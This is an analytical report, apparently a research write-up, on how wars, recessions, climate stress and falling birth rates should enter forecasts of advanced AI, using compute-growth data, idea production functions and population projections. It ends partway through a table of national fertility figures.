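# How population decline, wars, recessions and climate stress should enter forecasts of advanced AI

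## What AI progress runs on, and what counts as an outside shock

AI timeline forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. One such level is Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A more demanding one is transformative AI, which can do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Forecasters usually start by measuring how fast the AI industry's computing power and investment have grown and its algorithms have improved, then extrapolate those trends. They seldom account for wars, recessions, droughts or falling birth rates, although any of these could reduce the supply of something the industry needs.

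### The inputs

The main physical input is compute, or computing power. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large set of examples, and more compute has consistently produced better models. Since 2020 the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year, or about 10,000 times in all, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Companies did this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. They also need compute to test ideas and to serve finished models to customers.

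World supply is growing more slowly than that. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, estimates that the world's total AI compute is now growing about 2.2-fold a year and projects that this will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips are scarce.

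The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A group that starts with a quarter of the total and doubles its share every year has all of it after two years, and can then grow only as fast as the total supply of chips. Epoch AI expects the top companies' growth to become more closely tied to total chip production in this way within a few years. A loss of chips would then hurt these companies more than it would today, because a company that already holds most of the supply has few others left to outbid.

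Researchers develop better algorithms, which get more capability from each chip. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls these improvements "compute multipliers" and treats a model's overall capability as the product of those multipliers and its training compute. An older estimate in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* is that better algorithms did as much for language models as doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. According to Cotra, hiring has expanded the research workforce at a roughly steady exponential rate, but AI assistance now appears to add far more working capacity than hiring does.

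Money pays for the chips, the buildings and the researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Some of the money comes from customers. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The rest comes from investors and from the large cloud companies that build most of the data centres. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch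 AI's *AI data centers*. After that, the group as a whole has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace, which makes construction more vulnerable to a credit crisis than it was when profits covered the spending.

AI chips draw tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of New York state. Europe 2031 puts AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, as cited in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), the power needed to train a notable model has been doubling roughly every year and the size of training datasets every eight months. Data is hard for a war or a drought to damage, because copies can sit on several continents. Electricity is more exposed and slower to replace, because a gigawatt-scale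 data centre takes about two years to build.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. By Epoch AI's figures, the best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research itself are improving so quickly that testers have trouble keeping up (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

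METR also produced the most important recent evidence on the speed of progress. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in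 late 2025.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 once models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR found other material more persuasive than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help competitors. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the analysis of possible bottlenecks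 was also redacted. This makes it hard to check the judgment most relevant to outside shocks, which is METR's view that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why. Training compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so the entire speed-up has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of past progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays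 on its old path, tripling the rate of discovery then takes nine times the labour. Cotra rounds the range to between four and nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate, though such self-reports may well overstate the effect.

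If Cotra is even roughly right, a company whose researchers work as though they had ten times the hours depends less on the supply of new graduates than it did in 2023, and more on the chips that run its experiments and AI assistants. An outside shock would therefore harm such a company less than before if it removed people, but more if it removed chips.

### What a timeline forecast contains

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2032. The median is the end of 2028, and the remaining 20 per cent, in the years after 2032, is the tail. If a war starting at the beginning of 2030 delays everything still unfinished by three years, the median doesn't change, because half of the probability falls before the war, but the 80 per cent date moves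 from the end of 2032 to the end of 2035. A forecaster who reports only the median can therefore leave out a serious war without changing the reported date.

Forecasters' medians do move, usually because of news from inside the AI industry. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. It lists four reasons, all concerning AI systems and how to measure them: a revised version of METR's time-horizon measure, results from newly tested models, a shorter estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, and a lower guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

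Forecasts also differ in what they assume. A conditional forecast assumes that something will or won't happen, while an all-things-considered forecast estimates what will actually happen, weighing wars, laws, accidents and everything else by their likelihood. After METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its expected date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition rules out a pause that companies or governments choose. The wording doesn't cover an earthquake in Taiwan or a banking crisis, so a reader cannot tell whether the 2027 date already allows for them.

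Forecasters can also assume that a particular shock happens and predict its effects. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) assumes that the Strait of Hormuz stays closed to shipping for many more months and works out which parts of the AI supply chain would suffer. Forecasters can then build an overall view from a set of such forecasts, one for each shock worth considering.

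### Outside shocks

An outside shock is an event or trend whose main cause is not AI. Some, such as falling birth rates and global warming, unfold over decades, so there is little doubt that they will continue for a while, but how much they will matter is less certain. Others, such as wars, financial crises and pandemics, are sudden, and it is uncertain when or whether they will happen. Climate stress has both slow and sudden parts, since gradual warming makes sudden droughts and heatwaves more likely.

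This report leaves out regulation, safety pauses and wars fought over AI because they are reactions to AI. They could delay AI by years, and Lifland and colleagues argue for an industry-wide pause for that purpose. But the pressure to stop AI grows as models improve faster, so a forecaster needs a timeline before estimating these reactions. A forecaster can estimate the odds and effects of recessions and changes in birth rates from their long histories, before forecasting anything about AI.

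Outside shocks are not always easy to distinguish from the effects of AI itself. Epoch AI notes that during the 2026 war with Iran, the country's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale data centre under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. This counts as an outside shock because the causes of the war lay outside AI, even though the target was an AI project. A stock-market crash is harder to classify. It is an outside shock if it starts in the oil market, but mostly a result of AI if it starts because AI companies cannot earn back what they have spent, even though a developer looking for a loan would face much the same conditions in either case.

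### Likelihood and delay

For every driver, a forecast needs both the probability that it strikes before the milestone arrives and the delay it would cause if it did. Delay means the difference between the milestone's date with the shock and its date without it. People tend to confuse the two estimates, so they give too much weight to events that are frightening but unlikely, or familiar but with little effect on the date.

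In its analysis of the Iran war, Epoch AI rated each part of the supply chain separately for its risk of disruption and its importance to AI. It rated chip factories in Asia as critically important but at low risk, and investment from the Gulf states as medium to high in importance and at high risk. Importance is only a proxy for delay. Disruption to a vital input may cause little delay if companies hold stocks of it, can outbid other buyers for it or can recover the lost ground later. As a rough guide, an event that halves the pace of progress for one year, after which the old pace returns, delays progress by half a year. Catching up later would shorten that delay, and lasting damage would lengthen it.

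The likelihood of a shock before an AI milestone depends heavily on how far away the milestone is. For sudden events, a useful measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. The table shows how the cumulative chance grows over time when the hazard rate is constant. The rates are illustrative and do not describe any particular event.

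| Hazard rate per year | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 3% | 9% | 26% | 60% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |

An event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each year will probably not happen before a milestone three years away, but it probably will before one thirty years away. Over thirty years, several other such events will probably happen too, some more than once.

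The effect of slow trends depends even more on the forecast horizon. This year's birth rate has no bearing on the research workforce in 2029, but it directly affects the workforce in 2056, when people born in 2026 could be running laboratories. A trend that reduces some input by 1 per cent a year removes 3 per cent of it after three years and 26 per cent after thirty. The three-year loss would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in any estimate of AI progress.

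The importance of a delay also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so if a credit crisis stopped new projects today, most of the compute due before 2028 would still arrive, and a milestone expected in 2027 might be reached before the shortage was felt. A shock to chips already running, or to the factories that make them, would have an effect much sooner. A two-year delay that took effect within a three-year forecast would be a very large error, but it would matter little in a thirty-year forecast, where the range of dates is already decades wide.

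Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year until 2056, so if advanced AI takes thirty years to arrive, the present boom must have slowed long before then. AI would also have failed, for most of that time, to take over the research that METR now finds it speeding up. Progress would then depend much more on the number of human researchers and on ordinary economic growth, both of which are affected by shrinking populations and repeated crises. Forecasters who expect advanced AI in 2029 and those who expect it in 2056 therefore have good reason to give the same outside shock quite different weights.

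## Growth theory: how researchers and computing power turn into progress

The weight a forecaster should give to a shrinking workforce or a chip shortage depends on how research inputs turn into progress. Economists model this with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from current research effort and the stock of existing ideas. AI researchers now use the same equation, some with people as the main input and some with compute. This choice affects whether a forecast is more sensitive to birth rates or to chip production.

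### The idea production function

The usual form is:

dA/dt = θ · N^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas. It stands for productivity in studies of a whole economy and for the quality of algorithms in studies of AI. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much that stock grows per year. N is research effort, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

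The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries a year. If λ is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as many, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives g, the growth rate of ideas:

g = θ · N^λ / A^β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate to an eighth, unless the number of researchers rises eightfold.

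For g to stay constant, N^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. If research effort grows at rate n, then N^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate:

g = (λ/β) · n

Growth settles at this rate over time. When ideas grow faster than this, A^β outgrows N^λ and g falls; when they grow more slowly, g rises. With λ/β at one third, a research workforce growing by 3 per cent a year sustains 1 per cent annual growth in ideas. A workforce of constant size keeps making discoveries, but the growth rate drifts towards zero. Lasting growth in ideas therefore needs lasting growth in research effort, which economists call semi-endogenous growth.

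### A shrinking workforce

Most growth models assume that the population is stable or rising. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if it falls instead, since birth rates in rich countries are already too low to keep their populations stable. Jones treats everyone as a potential inventor, so N is simply the population, and lets it shrink at a constant rate η, so that N = N0 · e^(−ηt). Putting this into the production function and moving the A terms to one side gives:

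A^(β−1) dA = θ · N0^λ · e^(−ληt) dt

Integrating both sides from today, and writing g0 for today's growth rate, gives the path of ideas over time:

A(t) = A0 · [1 + (βg0/(λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As the years pass, the exponential term shrinks to nothing and ideas level off at a ceiling:

A0 · [1 + βg0/(λη)]^(1/β)

Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. Knowledge and living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero.

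With λ = 1, β = 3, a starting growth rate of 2 per cent and a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, βg0/(λη) is 6, and the ceiling on ideas is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9 times today's level. That is very low for a civilisation used to growing without limit, but ideas approach the ceiling slowly. After ten years, they reach 1.162 times today's level with the shrinking population and 1.170 times with a constant one, a gap of 0.6 per cent.

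When λ is 1, A depends only on the total number of researcher-years worked so far. A workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year will work as many researcher-years over its entire future as today's workforce would in a century if it stayed the same size. With the shrinking workforce, A therefore approaches the level that a constant workforce would reach in 100 years. We can use the same reasoning to express the gap in ideas as a delay.

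| Years ahead | Ideas, constant workforce (today = 1) | Ideas, workforce shrinking 1% a year | Shortfall | Delay to a milestone due in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.057 | 1.056 | 0.1% | 17 days |
| 10 | 1.170 | 1.162 | 0.6% | 6 months |
| 30 | 1.409 | 1.367 | 3% | 5.7 years |
| 100 | 1.913 | 1.686 | 12% | never reached |

The delays look long compared with the shortfalls because ideas grow so slowly in this example that making up even half a per cent takes months. The calculation also uses human researchers as the only input.

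Jones's calibration starts with income per person growing by 1 per cent a year and population shrinking by 1 per cent a year. It takes λ and β from case studies of several industries by Bloom and colleagues, which give a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 0.75. Income per person then levels off at 60 to 90 per cent above today's. Jones reports that getting halfway to this ceiling takes 85 to 133 years, but the paper's formula gives those figures for a population shrinking by half a per cent a year. At 1 per cent, it gives 49 to 73 years. Both ranges lie well beyond the dates in most AI forecasts.

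### Ways around the ceiling

In some growth models, growth can continue without rising research effort. The best known, Romer's from 1990, is equivalent to setting β to zero, so ideas never get harder to find and a constant population produces constant growth. Jones shows that progress still hits a ceiling in such a model if the population shrinks, because the growth rate falls in step with the number of people. The ceiling is higher, at A0 · e^(g0/η), or 7.4 times today's level with the numbers used above. The loss after ten years is about 1 per cent, slightly more than before. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for the distant future but very little for the next decade. The industry studies are evidence against a β of zero, since field after field has needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement.

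A more practical escape is to make better use of the people already alive. Kortum (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides responding to Jones's paper, argues that "we hardly tap the potential ingenuity already on Earth". Only a small share of people do research, and doubling that share would offset 69 years of population decline at 1 per cent a year. Kortum concedes that this is a one-off gain, which delays the problem without removing it, but 69 years is long enough for a forecast that ends in 2056. Jones is more doubtful about improving the quality of researchers. Education could make up for falling numbers of researchers indefinitely only if each generation left school more capable than the last after the same years of study, and Jones knows of no evidence for that.

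Governments might also raise birth rates, but Jones finds that this works only if they act in time. In a version of the model where parents choose how many children to have and the population shrinks by half a per cent a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1 per cent a year. By then each extra person adds too little to knowledge to justify raising more children. In the model, productivity growth takes about 260 years to fall that far from 2 per cent.

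Machines that do research are a much bigger challenge to the result. Jones acknowledges this in the paper's conclusion, writing that the results are not a forecast and that AI might keep ideas growing while the population falls. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large a machine workforce could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. Current systems fall short of human experts, but at Anthropic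 the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

If AI joins the research workforce, N becomes the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the number of AI researchers by 100 within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. With AI researchers multiplying that quickly, a 1 per cent annual decline in the human population would hardly matter.

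### Compute in place of people

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took human researchers out of the equation altogether and put compute in their place. They wanted to know how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on "effective compute", the product of training compute C and the quality of the algorithms A:

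Y = F(A · C)

The second is the idea production function with E, the compute that a company spends on experiments, as its only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε per cent. Then:

growth of Y = ε · (growth of C + growth of A)

By the long-run result derived earlier, with E in place of N, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a total that grows at rate k, both of them grow at k, and so:

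growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · k

Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which is possible in this model only if ε was constant too. As long as it remains so, time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Better algorithms offer no protection, because finding them takes experiments and experiments take chips. (Growth rates here are logarithmic: half of fivefold growth a year is the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold.)

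To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They estimated time horizons for Qwen from benchmark scores, and for Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. After allowing for different starting levels, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in 30 data points. This rose to 95 per cent after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long.

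That is decent support for one link in the argument, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It doesn't test the other link, from experimental compute to algorithms, because the algorithms within each family are identical. The points also bend slightly downwards at the top, which would mean each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain.

Whitfill and colleagues then fed in OpenAI's own plans for spending on compute, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The model forecasts 50 per cent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend simply continued. For 80 per cent reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. It is longer because higher reliability comes later, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute has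 slowed. If growth drops permanently to a fifth of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes five years to reach, and one that was two years away takes ten. When the researchers allowed for the slight downward bend in their data, the delay to one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability grew from two years to seven.

The 2025 forecast's calendar dates are out of date because they assume a time horizon that doubles every seven months. In METR's newer figures, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Chan and colleagues extrapolate a still faster recent trend and tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects lasting several months. If they are right, AI will handle month-long tasks before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans has much effect. The forecast's conclusion that a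 slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones still holds.

### How much do human researchers still matter?

An appendix to the same paper puts people back in. Research input becomes a mixture of experimental compute and human labour, in which a weight α on labour gives the percentage gain from 1 per cent more researchers, and compute has the remaining weight, 1 − α. The growth of the time horizon is then:

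ε · [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) · k + (λ/β) · α · n]

Whitfill and colleagues set λ/β at 0.95 and α, the weight on labour, at 0.67, and assume that staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, rather than 50. The value of α appears to be a mistake. It comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where 0.67 is the weight on compute, based on the share of research spending that goes on chips. Labour's weight should therefore be about 0.33, which makes staff matter even less.

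A forecaster can use this formula to estimate the effect of demographic decline. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and a shrinking pool of graduates lowers the growth of research staff by one percentage point a year. The growth of the time horizon then falls by about 0.1 per cent of its normal value if labour's weight is 0.33, and by about 0.3 per cent if it is 0.67. The resulting delay is one to three days over three years, and four to ten days over ten years. Halving the growth of compute for one year causes a delay of more than five months.

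The contrast arises almost entirely because compute is growing so fast. When one input multiplies by five each year, a one-point change in anything else has little effect by comparison. If compute grew by only a few per cent a year, as the inputs to most sciences do, the supply of researchers would matter much more in the same formula.

### Turning lost compute growth into delay

A year at half the normal pace costs half a year of progress. If the pace is proportional to compute growth, the total delay from an outside shock is therefore the sum, over time, of the fraction of normal compute growth that the shock removes:

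delay = sum over years of (1 − actual compute growth / normal compute growth)

The table applies the rule to shocks that last one year, with normal growth of fivefold a year. The growth rates are again logarithmic.

| What compute does during the year | Fraction of normal growth lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.2-fold | 50% | 6 months |
| Doubles | 57% | 7 months |
| Does not grow | 100% | 12 months |
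| Falls by half | 143% | 17 months |

Compute can also grow faster than normal after a shock, for instance when a chipmaker delivers a backlog of orders. The fraction lost is then negative, which reduces the total. If compute returns to its old path, milestones after the recovery are delayed only by a short lag while the algorithms catch up. When a shock ends before a milestone is due, the forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of the loss is permanent.

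The delay caused by a given loss of compute also depends on how fast compute would otherwise be growing. Suppose an event permanently removes half of a company's chips and leaves the growth rate unchanged. At fivefold growth a year, the company makes up the loss in five months. At the 1.25-fold annual growth that Europe 2031 projects for the world's AI compute by 2031, it needs just over three years. A forecaster who expects advanced AI in the 2030s should therefore allow a longer delay for the same damage than one who expects it in 2028.

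The rule describes the long-run effect of a change in compute growth. In the model, a slowdown immediately makes newly trained systems less powerful than they would otherwise have been, but the rate of algorithmic progress adjusts gradually. With λ at 1 and experimental compute growing about 3.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, half of the adjustment takes around six months. A milestone due within a few months of a shock would therefore be delayed by less than the rule implies. Companies can reduce the delay further by moving chips from serving customers to research, since the model includes only the compute used for research and training.

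### Can AI research speed itself up without more compute?

Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If such a singularity is possible, a halt in chip supplies would not halt progress, and the delay rule would fail.

Whether progress can accelerate by itself depends on two quantities. The first is the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort. The second is how easily thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the two combine once AI can do everything a human researcher does, so that better software means more researchers per chip. If thinking can easily replace experiments, progress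 accelerates by itself when r is above 1. If labour and compute each have a fixed weight, as in the appendix on staff, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, so a weight of one third requires r above 3. If every discovery needs a certain amount of experimental compute, more thinkers cannot help, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the number of published papers and the rate of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. These are all above 1, but Ho and Whitfill point out that allowing for compute's weight cuts the effective returns to a third of those values, below 1 in every case. Their estimate from OpenAI's staff and spending is 0.95, which is below 1 even before that adjustment.

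Chan and colleagues think these estimates may be too high for a world where compute has stopped growing. The data come from years when compute and software improved together, so some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have come from the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at high levels of compute than at low ones. Past returns would therefore be a poor guide for a company that lost access to new chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run, and because more capable researchers may contribute more than additional ones.

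The evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments is weaker still. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so companies should have shifted heavily towards chips if the two are good substitutes. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily stand in for the other and zero when the two work only in fixed proportions. Their basic model gave 2.58, which implies that thinking can easily replace compute. But the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the largest training runs, which grow more expensive as models grow. When they counted those experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero.

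So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite answers, and there is good reason to distrust both, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. In one check in a later paper, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that training takes only a tenth of total compute, which would make research compute several times larger than training compute.

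Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is probably a soft bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This would not help if only near-frontier experiments counted and their number stayed fixed. But the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. Algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were a hard limit, but it has not. This seems the best argument against the zero-elasticity result, though it shows only that companies could keep making progress with fewer large experiments while their total compute was still growing very quickly.

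Forethought also asks how fast software could improve if a company had unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers but only today's chips. Epoch AI had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing, which implies a maximum of about six times the present pace. Forethought considers a maximum below ten times implausible, because good researchers could gain so much from smaller, better designed experiments. It tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

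More recent work estimates how close today's AI is to the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Two of the researchers added in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Tadepalli, using a model that separates which research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them, finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability,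 and the model omits the limits that experiments and training runs might impose. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, without faster growth in training compute to explain it, refutes the idea that the ratio between the two growth rates is fixed. It doesn't refute the proportional model, because feedback from AI doing research can raise that ratio without becoming self-sustaining. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality times compute, and that labour and compute have weights of one third and two thirds. With r at 0.95, the production function then gives long-run algorithmic growth of about 1.4 times compute growth, up from 0.95 times without the feedback. Halving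 compute growth still eventually halves algorithmic growth, so the delay rule holds as long as feedback stays below the threshold at which it becomes self-sustaining.

Above the threshold, the kind of damage matters more. When machines do all the research, losing half the chips removes half the experiments and half the researchers, so research effort halves however good the software is. With λ equal to 1, a stretch of algorithmic progress that would need 12 months on today's chips takes about 7 months if compute grows fivefold a year. If deliveries of new chips stop, it takes the full 12 months, a delay of 5 months, whereas the proportional rule would give an indefinite delay. If half the installed chips also go out of service, it takes 24 months.

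## Population data: who will be available to do research, and when

Population is easier to forecast twenty years ahead than any other outside driver, because almost everyone who will be doing research in 2046 is already alive. Longer-range forecasts depend on how many children people will choose to have, and demographers disagree about that.

### When the world's population will peak

The usual measure of birth rates is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a rich country's population stable. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the standard set of projections, projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from the UN's estimate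 of about 30 per cent ten years earlier.

Others expect an earlier and lower peak. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 9.73 billion in 2064, with a range of 8.84 to 10.9 billion. *Terra Incognita*, by the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), puts it at about 9 billion around 2056. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they found births in 37 countries had recently been 9.3 per cent below UN projections. They also argue that the world as a whole needs about 2.20 children per woman to replace itself, because more children die young in poor countries. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) notes that published estimates of the current world rate run from 2.2 to 2.29. These are all within a tenth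 of a child of that replacement rate, so it is unclear whether the world has already fallen below it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether very low birth rates will recover. The UN's model pulls them back up towards a long-term level estimated partly from countries where fertility has risen before. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) examined 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those have since fallen back below 1.5. Ciganda and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, without assuming that fertility would recover. In tests on past data, its fifteen-year forecasts were as accurate as the UN model's. It forecasts more countries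 below 1.5 in 2038 than the UN does, but fewer at the extreme lows in the most pessimistic projections. This is decent evidence that the UN is too optimistic, but not that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick have the right date.

The dispute matters less for AI forecasts than a gap of 1.3 billion people suggests. Even if the earliest of these dates is right, the world's population will keep growing for another thirty years. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (IMF, 2025) reports projections for 2050 ranging from 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion, and most of the people who account for the difference would be under 25 then.

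The countries that do most AI research and make most of the chips have much lower birth rates than the world average. The first four rows below use UN figures from *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026), and the last uses data from Taiwan's government.

| Country or region | Children per woman | Recent population | Projected population |
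|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.57 | 345 million | 421 million in 2100 |
| Western Europe | 1.54 | 199 million | 185 million in 2100 |
| China | 1.02 | 1,419 million | 639 million in 2100 |
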